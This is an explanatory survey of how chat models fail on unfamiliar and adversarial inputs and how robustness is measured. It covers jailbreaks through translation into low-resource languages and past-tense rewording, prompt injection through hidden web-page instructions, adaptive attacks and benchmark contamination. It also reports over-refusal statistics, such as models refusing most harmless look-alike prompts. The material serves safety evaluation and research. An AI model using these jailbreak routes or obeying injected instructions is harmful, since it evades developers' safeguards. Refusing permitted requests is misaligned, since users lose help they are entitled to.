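# Making chat models robust to unfamiliar and adversarial inputs: proposed remedies and their evidence

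## Unexpected inputs and why chat models fail on them

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a large language model that its developer has trained to hold a conversation, answer questions, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Chat models do well on everyday questions because their training data contained many similar ones. They have more trouble with unfamiliar inputs, such as text in a language that the training data barely covered or a kind of document that did not exist when the developer collected the data. They also have more trouble when a user deliberately looks for wording that makes them fail.

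*Robustness in Large Language Models*, a survey by Kumar and Mishra (2025), defines robustness as a model's ability to perform consistently and behave as intended when inputs, contexts or data distributions vary. This broad definition covers typing errors, paraphrases and deliberate manipulation, and it includes safety and fairness as well as accuracy.

Most research works on one of two narrower problems. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is of a kind that was rare or absent in training, whether or not an attacker is involved. An adversarial input is one that somebody chose or altered to make the model fail. An input can be both. A harmful request in Somali is out of distribution for most models, and it is also adversarial if the sender chose Somali to try to get past a refusal.

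### How a chat model is made

Developers build chat models in stages, and most keep the data secret. But with *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the Allen Institute for AI released the data behind every stage of its models, so anyone can count what went into them.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on about 150 to 200 billion more from selected material and long documents. A pretrained model can continue text on almost any subject, but it does not reliably answer the person who wrote to it.

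Instruction tuning teaches the model that habit by training it on prompts paired with good replies. It is a form of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen data set. The smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model trained on about 2.27 million such examples, nearly three quarters of which were mathematics, science or code.

The next stage is preference training, in which the model sees two replies to one prompt and learns to favour the better one. In the classic version, people choose the better reply. The Olmo team instead made 200,000 pairs by taking the good reply from a strong model and the bad one from a much weaker model. A final round of reinforcement learning used roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, and rewarded replies that passed a check.

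Developers usually mix harmful requests, paired with refusals, into the other training data rather than training refusal in a separate stage. In Olmo 3, about 90,000 of the instruction examples (4%) and about 12,000 of the preference pairs (6%) came from safety data sets. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all training after the base model at 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, less than 1% of the pretraining total.

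Each stage therefore covers only a sample of what people may later type. Pretraining uses a vast sample, but it misses whatever people wrote afterwards and contains few examples of rare kinds of text. The later stages use far smaller samples, so the model has to extrapolate from a few million examples to everything that pretraining enabled it to process. It may not extrapolate by the rule its developers intended. Kumar and Mishra point to spurious correlations as a leading cause of failure. For instance, in tests where a model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another, models have learned to answer "contradiction" whenever the sentences contain words such as "no" or "never". This shortcut mostly agrees with the real rule on the training data but less often on new data, so accuracy drops.

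Kumar and Mishra also distinguish two kinds of distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answers stay the same, for example when a model trained on film reviews is given reviews of kettles. In concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes, for example when a slang word turns from an insult into praise. More varied training data helps with covariate shift, but it helps less with concept shift because the old examples are now wrong.

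### Average loss and worst-case loss

Machine learning has a formula for each of the two problems. Both start from ordinary training, which uses a loss $\ell$, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. If $f$ is the model, $x$ an input and $y$ its correct answer, ordinary training looks for the $f$ with the lowest average loss over a data set $\mathcal{D}$. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, write the out-of-distribution version like this:

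$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{H}} \; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}^e} \; \ell[f(x), y]$$

Read from right to left, the formula averages the loss over inputs from one distribution $e$, such as hotel reviews, then averages again over all the distributions in a collection $\mathcal{Q}$, and selects the model with the smallest result from the available models $\mathcal{H}$. The difficulty is that $\mathcal{Q}$ includes distributions from which the developer has no data.

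The adversarial version replaces the outer average with a search:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{H}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \; \max_{|\delta| \le \epsilon} \; \ell[f(x+\delta), y]$$

Here $\delta$ is a perturbation, a change to the input that should not change the right response, and $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed. For every input, the formula counts only the loss from the most damaging allowed change. The average of those worst cases is the robust risk. (Adversarial training tries to minimise it directly, by alternating between finding damaging changes and correcting the model on them.)

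The two quantities can differ enormously. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly for one rewording in a thousand. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one 0, the average loss over those rewordings is 0.001, but the worst-case loss is 1, since an attacker needs only one rewording that works. A developer can therefore remove most of the errors that ordinary users meet while barely reducing the robust risk. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that research on attacks against language models has stalled. They think there has been some progress on the average case and hardly any on the worst.

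The adversarial formula comes from work on image classifiers, and it fits them well. A typical rule lets an attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. A person looking at an altered photograph of a cat still sees the same cat, so any other label is an error. Without the limit, the test would be pointless, because an attacker could replace the cat with a dog and change the correct label. Pixel values also vary smoothly, so a program can calculate which tiny changes raise the loss fastest and make them.

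In text, there is no tiny step between one word and another. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) also notes that readers can see any altered character, and that many automatic attacks on text fail to preserve its meaning. The number of changed letters doesn't show whether the meaning has changed. Deleting the word "not" removes three letters and reverses a sentence's meaning, while a careful paraphrase may replace nearly every word without changing the request.

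Open-ended chat also has no fixed label. A request for advice has many good replies, and whether a reply is harmful is a matter of judgement, which researchers usually leave to a judge model that also makes mistakes. The limit on how much an attacker may change an input no longer serves its purpose either. Rando and colleagues explain that developers want certain content never to appear, whatever the input, so the attacker has no original input to stay close to and may write anything.

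Rando and colleagues argue that it is very hard to define or test whether a chat model never produces harmful knowledge, because the same knowledge can take many forms. They take seriously the objection that the problem should be easier for chat models, which only have to keep some outputs from ever appearing, whereas an image classifier has to say "guacamole" for guacamole and never for cats. They want researchers to spend more effort on narrow, well-defined problems, but concede that the narrow image problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

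### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

Wang and colleagues were among the first to run both kinds of test on a chat model. They tested ChatGPT, as it ran on 13 February 2023, and nine other language models, giving each model the questions without any fine-tuning. The tests were small because OpenAI did not yet offer a programming interface for ChatGPT. They report a total of 2,089 examples over nine tasks, though their counts for the separate tasks add up to 2,237.

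The adversarial half of the evaluation used existing language tests that other researchers had altered with typing errors, distracting additions and human rewriting. It also included ANLI, a data set of sentence pairs that people wrote specifically to fool earlier models. The task is to determine whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The out-of-distribution half used two data sets published in 2022, after the reported end of ChatGPT's training data: product reviews from the retailer Flipkart, and synthetic patient records with 50 possible diagnoses.

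| Test | Items | Random guessing | DeBERTa-L | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered film-review sentences, % wrong | 148 | 50.0 | 66.9 | 39.9 |
| ANLI, % wrong | 1,200 | 66.7 | 69.3 | 55.3 |
| New product reviews, F1 | 331 | 20.0 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| Diagnosis with 50 classes, F1 | 100 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 20.2 |

The upper two rows give attack success rates, where lower is better. An attack succeeded if the model mislabeled a text, so 39.9% means 59 wrong answers out of 148. The texts were fixed in advance and not adapted to ChatGPT. The lower two rows give F1 scores, which combine how often a model's labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds; 100 is perfect.

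ChatGPT beat every other model on all the adversarial classification tasks, but on ANLI it was not far ahead of guessing. On the product reviews it only tied with DeBERTa-L, which was small even then, at 435 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Some of the items were also doubtful. For example, the official answer for the altered film-review sentence "i think you 're here for raunchy college humor" was "positive". ChatGPT chose "negative", but many people might also be unsure which is right.

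These scores are out of date because OpenAI has replaced the model many times, and Wang and colleagues warned that classification tests have little to do with how robust ChatGPT was in conversation. The paper is more useful for its list of remedies to try. It suggests that model owners could add adversarial inputs to the training data, then keep training on new ones written by people or generated by algorithms. People who adapt someone else's model need fine-tuning methods that do not carry over its defects. For unfamiliar inputs, Wang and colleagues mention better prompts, regularisation (techniques that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely) and test sets from rarer domains.

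They wanted the rarer domains because they doubted their own out-of-distribution results. The reviews and patient records were new, but product reviews and medical questions are common online, so ChatGPT may well have trained on very similar text.

### Why refusals fail

None of those tests involved a harmful request. Once chat models reached the public, jailbreaks and prompt injections drew more attention. A jailbreak is an adversarial input that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who hides an instruction in text that the model reads during a task, such as a web page. The model should treat that text as data. The attack succeeds if the model follows the hidden instruction, for example by sending an email its user never asked for.

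The opposite error is over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A model that refused everything would look perfectly safe on a test with only harmful requests, and some models come close to refusing everything. Ettinger and colleagues report a comparison in which one model scored 99.6 on harmful prompts and 5.7 on harmless prompts that looked like them.

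*Jailbroken* (2023) proposed the two explanations of jailbreaks that are now standard, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Objectives compete because training teaches a model to be helpful and follow instructions, but also to avoid harm. These aims usually agree, but when an input sets them against each other, the model does not always avoid harm. Generalisation is mismatched when the model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training did not cover. Pretraining covers thousands of styles, formats and languages, and refusal examples cover far fewer, so a model can process some inputs well without having learned to be cautious about them.

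The evidence for this account comes from new attacks designed around the two ideas. These attacks succeeded on every prompt in a collection of unsafe requests from the developers' own tests of GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, and they did better than earlier improvised jailbreaks. This shows that the ideas are useful for finding weaknesses, but it is weaker evidence about what happens inside the models. *Jailbroken* also argues that scale alone will not remove either problem, since a more capable model with the same safety training has more abilities which that training doesn't cover.

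Translation is the simplest test of mismatched generalisation because it changes only the language of the request. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for four West African languages, found that refusal rates for harmful requests fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in those languages. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four small downloadable models 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. The models refused 83% to 100% of the English versions and 5% to 60% of the Somali ones.

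Harmful help accounts for only part of the gap. Three of the four models mostly produced Somali output that was off topic, incoherent or in the wrong language. Llama-3.1-8B, which refused every English request, refused 7 in Somali, complied with 12 and gave an unclear reply to 81. When Dahir tried 50 harmless Somali prompts, the same model gave a helpful answer to 2% of them. In Somali it had lost most of its other abilities along with its refusals, which is a different failure from the one that *Jailbroken* describes. Gemma-2-9B is closer to that description, because it could write Somali, though imperfectly, and nine of its ten compliant replies were coherent. Aya-23-8B wrongly refused 34% of the harmless prompts.

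*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examined models' activations, the numbers they compute internally while processing an input. In languages with little training data, the activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, though less strongly than in English. This was true even in several cases where the model seldom refused. This suggests that the ability to tell the two kinds of request apart carries over to other languages better than the tendency to refuse.

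How much of this remains depends heavily on the model. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI safety institutes tested two mid-sized open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. Safeguards outside English were only slightly worse, within about 10% to 15% of the English results. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) retested 13 models from 2025 and 2026, also in ten languages, and found that the translation gap had largely closed. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the gap was within 1% either way. Plain translation is therefore mostly a problem for small or older models and in languages that few developers test.

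Changing the tense of a request has caused the same problem within English. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) tested harmful requests rephrased as questions about how people did something in the past. On GPT-4o, the attack success rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% with 20 past-tense attempts per request. Some of that rise came from the extra attempts, so the effect of tense alone must be smaller. Future-tense versions worked less well, which suggests that the models had learned to treat historical questions as more innocent than hypothetical ones.

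The researchers could defend GPT-3.5 Turbo against these rewordings by adding past-tense examples to its fine-tuning data, but by then they knew which examples to add.

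## Testing on unfamiliar and reworded inputs

To test a chat model on unfamiliar inputs, a researcher has to know what the model has already seen. Most developers keep their training data secret, so researchers use four kinds of input that the model is less likely to have seen: text newer than the model, text from rare domains, private questions, and altered versions of well-known questions.

### Choosing questions the model has not seen

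Testing a model on text written after its training data ends rules out memorisation, but new text is often much like old text, as with the product reviews in the 2023 ChatGPT study. The test also no longer rules out memorisation once the developer trains a newer model, whose training data may include the text.

Rare domains, such as a language with little written material, are more likely to be truly unfamiliar to a model. But a low score is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge or may have it and fail to use it when a question looks unusual. To tell which, a researcher also needs to test the model on the same questions in a familiar form.

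Private questions avoid the problem of public copies, but they are expensive to write and grade. For OpenAI's GDPval test, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. Outsiders also can't inspect unpublished questions, so they have to trust that the questions are sound.

Researchers can directly compare a model's accuracy on original and altered versions of the same questions. MATH-Perturb has two sets of altered competition problems, one that changes surface details such as the numbers and one that changes the underlying logic. If accuracy falls on the altered problems, the model may have memorised the originals, but the new problems may also be harder.

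### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It inflates the model's score because the model has already seen questions that are assumed to be new to it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways this happens. When developers collect training data from the web, they may include a test's public files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. Fine-tuning data may contain similar questions and answers, and some developers may add test items deliberately to raise their scores.

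The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows how memorization can undermine a popular measure. It has 500 problems from public software projects, and a model passes if its fix satisfies a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 had 15 turns per problem to get three other models to reveal details they remembered. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview all reproduced the original human fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks.

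OpenAI also audited 138 problems that an earlier model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the hidden checks rejected correct repairs or required features that the problem didn't mention. A model that can reproduce the original fix from its training data can pass such a check, while a more capable model that wasn't trained on the fix may fail. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too.

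*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for contamination in four base models (models before instruction tuning). The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test, with their answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in the coding test HumanEval this way, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

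The researchers then marked every reproduced item as wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four. This correction is deliberately harsh, since a model might have solved some of those items without having seen them. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100 to 3.7, which surely underestimates its coding ability. The correction also misses any item that a model learned from but doesn't reproduce.

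Reworded copies of test questions are harder to find than exact ones, because developers' filters mostly look for matching strings of text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the open training data of Olmo 3 for items that differ from a test question in wording but teach the same solution. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a harder programming test. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of these copies.

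Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the unseen half. When copies made up 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate the researchers estimated for real training data, accuracy on the unseen questions rose by 10 to 11 points. They had found no natural copies of MuSR in the Olmo data, so the experiment shows the possible effect of contamination at that rate, not its effect on Olmo's published score.

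This result is a problem for private test sets, because training on copies of a public test's questions can also raise scores on a private test built the same way. The gains mostly did not carry over to related tests, although the comparison test for MuSR was weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it.

New test questions help only until models become familiar with them. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that a new coding test, DeepSWE, separated models that had looked similar on SWE-bench Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 39% on the older test to zero on the new one, and GPT-5.5 led with 70%. By November, a modified version called MaxxBench had changed the tasks' requirements or starting code. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on 89 of the original tasks and 68.0% on the modified ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of these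 drops may reflect harder tasks, but they suggest that a high score on a six-month-old test can already overstate general ability.

### Scoring several wordings of one question

A simpler way to alter a question is to keep the task the same and change only its presentation, by adding typing errors, paraphrasing, reordering the answer options, changing the layout or inserting irrelevant text. Earlier work established that these changes affect results. PromptBench tested altered instructions in 2023, and studies in 2024 found large changes in performance from formatting alone and recommended reporting results over many paraphrases. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes another 2024 study, by Cao and colleagues, in which even strong models did much worse on the least favourable wording of each request, and it was often impossible to predict which wording that would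 be.

There are three common ways to score such a test. The mean is the average accuracy over all wordings. The spread is usually the gap between the best and worst wording. The worst-case score counts a question as right only if the model answers every wording correctly. If $Y_{ij}$ is 1 when the model gets question $i$ right under wording $j$, and 0 otherwise, the worst-case score over $n$ questions is

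$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_j Y_{ij}$$

Subtracting this from 1 gives the robust risk, with the tested wordings as the only allowed perturbations.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in five wordings and is 90% accurate on each. The mean is 90% and the spread is zero. The worst-case score still depends on which questions it gets wrong:

| Where the errors fall | Mean | Spread | Right on all five | Variance due to wording |
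|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 10 questions every time | 90% | 0 | 90% | 0% |
| Independently for each wording | 90% | 0 | 59% | 80% |
| A different 10 questions each time | 90% | 0 | 50% | 89% |

The middle figure of 59% is $0.9^5$. The last column, a more informative measure of spread, gives the share of the variation between right and wrong answers that comes from rewording the same question. The rest comes from some questions being harder than others.

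Tran (2026) describes *perturber*, a software tool with 68 ways to alter a text. Swapping easily confused words changed about fifty answers on every tested model, but each model's overall accuracy stayed almost the same because a similar number of answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

The mean score across wordings is the best guide to how often ordinary users will get a right answer, if the tested wordings resemble theirs. The worst-case score is better for applications where a single failure is serious. But it tends to fall as researchers add wordings, so two worst-case scores are comparable only if they were measured on the same set of wordings.

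These scores also assume that the rewording kept the meaning. Tran's judge model accepted 74% of word-level changes, such as typos, as keeping the meaning. But it also accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France", so the judge was not very reliable. Free-form replies also need checking, because a summary can stay similar overall while a name, number or conclusion changes, and a general similarity score may miss the change (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*).

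### Measurements on recent models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is one of the broadest studies of this kind. The researchers altered eight existing tests and gave them to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models, which anyone can download. In their own checks, 99.8% of the judged items kept the information needed to answer. The table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on the six multiple-choice tests. Each figure uses the change of its type that lowered accuracy the most on each test.

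| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Stray characters before and after | Added personas, emotion or explanation | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
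| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos and similar changes hurt every model, and the commercial ones did not hold up much better. Stray characters hurt Qwen3-8B and both Llama 3.1 models even more than typos did, but did little harm to the commercial models. Added personas, emotion or explanation were a serious problem mainly for Llama 3.1 8B. Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5, but GPT-4o wrote them and may have made some questions clearer. These losses are somewhat larger than a typical user would see, because they come from picking the worst of several changes. But errors can add up, and some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU by up to about 45%.

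Romanou and colleagues estimate that wording accounts for about half of the variance in most open-weight models' answers and over a quarter in the commercial models' answers. These figures are upper limits because the researchers ran each question only once per wording, so they could not separate the effect of wording from random variation in the answers.

A single type of change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, though even a swap between two nearly equal models counted. With no solved examples in the prompt, the correlation between the old and new rankings (where 1 means an identical order) was 0.87 to 0.91 for split words or extra spaces around punctuation, and 0.63 to 0.67 for added quotation marks or line breaks.

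The test set-up can affect a model's score even more than the wording of the questions. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 open-weight models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 set-ups, which varied the order of the options, the format of the prompt and the scoring method. Some set-ups scored the model's written answer, while others scored the option the model gave the highest probability. Gemma4-31B's score ranged from 31% to 89%, and it answered only about 4% of the questions correctly under all 26 set-ups.

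Guessing would give 25%, so a set-up that gives a strong model 31% is probably failing to measure what it has learned. The result therefore doesn't show that the model has learned only 4% of the answers. The scoring method caused more of the instability than the prompt format or the order of the options. Parupudi also found that four models each came first under at least one set-up, but two of them did so only once, with leads of one question and three questions.

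*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. A program that looks for answers in a fixed format marks a correct reply as wrong if the model phrases it differently, and comparing the probabilities of the answer options can also mislead. The tested models looked much more stable when judge models assessed the meaning of their replies instead. This is a good reason to discount the most extreme swings in scores. The objection may also apply to some Brittlebench results, since the multiple-choice tests asked for an answer letter.

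### Does ordinary accuracy predict OOD accuracy?

If the best model on an ordinary test were also the best on unfamiliar inputs, developers could skip most of this work. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that this is often true for image models. They trained many models on one data set, measured each model's accuracy on new images from the same source and on images from a different source, and plotted the two numbers against each other. The points fell close to a straight line:

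$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{in-distribution accuracy}) + b$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% is a larger step on it than a rise from 50% to 51%. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the pair of data sets. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the line explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of the set. Models of different designs and sizes fell on the same line. OOD accuracy was usually lower than ordinary accuracy, but the models ranked in almost the same order on both.

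The relation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images did not hold on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which models look for tumours. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Some kinds of artificial image noise also weakened the relation. On wildlife photographs, models first trained on a broader image collection followed a different linear trend from the other models.

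When models' scores on the ordinary test and in the new setting rise together along a line, a buyer can choose the model with the best ordinary score, while expecting a lower score in use. Otherwise, the ordinary score may be almost no help in predicting performance in the new setting, and the buyer has to test on data from that setting. The buyer needs some of that data even to tell which case applies.

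Miller and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy on new examples that the models had not trained on, but a chat model may have trained on the public test used to score it. Memorised answers then raise its score without making it any better elsewhere. The Brittlebench rankings suggest that ordinary scores still help separate strong models from weak ones, but a lead of a point or two is poor evidence of better performance on unfamiliar inputs.

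### Allowing for differences that nobody recorded

When a developer has graded answers from one setting but only ungraded questions from a new one, the usual way to estimate accuracy in the new setting is to reweight the old data. If long questions are twice as common in the new setting, each long question in the old data counts double. A second model can also predict the loss from a question's features, which helps correct errors in the weights.

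Reweighting can only adjust for features that someone has measured. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) identifies two kinds of missing information, which are facts outside the text, such as who wrote it and why, and facts in the text that are lost when a model converts it into a list of numbers. If the missing facts affect both how difficult a question is and how common it is in the new setting, the estimate will be wrong even with perfect weights for everything else.

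Lin and colleagues therefore calculate how bad the loss could be:

$$L_{\text{worst}} = L_{\text{adjusted}} + \rho\, C_Y\, C_D\, \sigma\, \nu$$

$L_{\text{adjusted}}$ is the reweighted estimate. Two of the quantities can be calculated from the data: $\sigma$, the typical error when predicting the loss from the visible features, and $\nu$, which grows as the weights become more uneven. The user has to assume values for the other three. $C_Y$ is how much the missing facts would improve the prediction of the loss, $C_D$ is how much they would change the weights, and $\rho$ is how closely these two effects are correlated. If any of these three is zero, the missing facts add no error to the estimate.

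For example, suppose the adjusted error rate is 20%, $\sigma$ is 0.4 and $\nu$ is 1.1. The worst-case error rate is 24.4% if the three assumed numbers multiply to 0.1, and 42% if they multiply to 0.5. To choose plausible values for these numbers, a developer can hide some known features and measure how much the estimate changes.

The researchers tested this on GPT-4.1, with the original MATH problems as the old setting and MATH-Perturb as the new one. Ordinary reweighting underestimated the error rate on both sets of altered problems, and did so by more when the logic had changed. The bound reached the true error rate once they assumed that the missing factors were strong enough. This is weak support for the method, because a bound that grows with the assumed strength will eventually reach the true rate. To find the strength at which it did, they also needed graded answers from the new setting,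 which a developer normally lacks.

The method also assumes that every kind of text in the new setting had some chance of appearing in the old one, and that the relation between inputs and loss stays the same once all the facts are known, so it doesn't cover wholly new kinds of input or concept shift. Even when these assumptions hold, the assumed value is difficult to choose. When Lin and colleagues trained small models to minimise the worst-case loss, the best value was about 0.8 for predicting the emotional tone of sentences and about 0.06 for detecting hate speech. Beyond those values, extra caution made the models less accurate in the new setting.

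## Testing against attackers

Scores on unfamiliar inputs are mostly averages over questions that weren't chosen to make the model fail. An attacker chooses inputs for that purpose and tries again when one doesn't work, so a test against attackers has to measure how much effort it takes to make the model fail. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of adversarial inputs on which the model fails. The ASR depends on so many of the tester's choices that readers can learn very little from it alone.

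### What a tester has to specify

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) sorts attackers by their access. A white-box attacker can inspect the whole model and its defences. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the replies, and a grey-box attacker has a level of access between the two.

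Most people who attack a commercial chat model have only black-box access. Researchers still prefer white-box tests where possible, because full access allows the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate estimate of how well a defence works. Schwinn and colleagues also cite Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works.

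Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access and can also fine-tune it until it stops refusing. Some studies exclude fine-tuning, including *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which also excludes attacks in which the user writes the start of the model's reply. This is reasonable in a study of prompts, but the results don't show what a determined person can do with a downloaded model.

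The tester also has to set limits on attempts, conversation turns and computing power. The 13 attacks that Xu and colleagues ran on Llama-3-8B ranged from about 900 to about 444,000 tokens on average. Two attacks with the same attack success rate can therefore pose very different threats.

Next, the tester needs a list of harmful requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a common choice, lists 510 harmful behaviours and compares 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. Schwinn and colleagues object that it counts copyright violations along with other harms, although some developers never trained their models to avoid reproducing published text. Such a model can score badly even if the attack didn't change its behaviour. They recommend measuring one type of harm at a time.

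A person or program must then decide whether each reply is harmful. Early studies searched replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted every reply without one as a successful attack. *StrongREJECT* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) instead pairs 313 forbidden requests with a judge model that gives refusals zero and scores other replies on how specific and convincing they are. Many published jailbreaks were much less effective by this measure than their creators had reported, because the model stopped refusing but gave vague or useless answers.

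Testers also need harmless requests, to catch defences that work by refusing more of everything. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 harmful prompts for contrast.

Developers were slow to agree on which safety tests to use. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran HarmBench, XSTest and three other tests on 24 models because each developer was reporting results from its own narrow selection. They cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024.

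### Static and adaptive attacks

Most benchmarks use static attacks, which are fixed before the defence is known, because they are easy to rerun and give every model the same inputs. But Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a technical report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly because developers patch them. They add that a new attack built on the same idea may still succeed. Some defences that stopped known attacks have failed on newly generated prompts.

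The result can also depend on which attack is used. In tests by Xu and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-mini never failed against one automated attack but failed 68.5% of the time against another. Qwen2.5-Max never failed against either of those attacks, but it failed 73% of the time against one that spread the request over several turns.

Schwinn and colleagues explain that even a strong attack gives only a lower limit on the worst damage an allowed change to an input can do, because a better attack may find something worse. A mathematical proof can set an upper limit, but researchers have not managed to scale such proofs to large language models. An attack success rate of zero therefore means only that the attacker tested failed within the budget given.

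An adaptive attack, designed or tuned against the defence being tested, usually gives a more realistic attack success rate. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attacks broke most of 12 published defences, though the original papers for many of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

### The precedent of image classifiers

Research on image classifiers went through the same cycle. For about a decade, researchers published defences against altered images, and others broke most of them, often with attack methods that already existed when the defence came out. Many defences only made it harder for a standard program to calculate which changes would help the attacker, and small adjustments to the program got round them.

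In 2025, Schwinn and colleagues warned that research on language models was repeating these errors on a harder problem, as did Rando, Zhang and colleagues in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. Testers can check an attack on an image model by letting it change the image without limit. The attack can then replace the image entirely and should always succeed, so if it fails, there is a mistake in the test. Automated attacks on language models often fail even without limits and against undefended models. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and the tester can't easily tell which.

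Both groups noted that people were still better than automated methods at finding jailbreaks. FAR.AI's July 2026 results fit this, since experts who chose which techniques to combine found far more working attacks than random search did. But random search is a weak form of automation, so these results do not show that people still beat the best automated attackers.

Rando and colleagues add that companies update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may not be able to repeat a result. They want each paper to state whether it demonstrates a real security problem or aims at scientific understanding. For a security problem, a clearly harmful output is useful evidence even if nobody can define harm precisely.

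Some researchers think layered safeguards may be good enough without any guarantee about the worst case, if they make attacks slow, expensive and unreliable. The case for this view depends on measuring how much effort an attack takes, and the success rate for single attempts is a poor guide to that.

### Repeated attempts

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, gives the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt has the same chance $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

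$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

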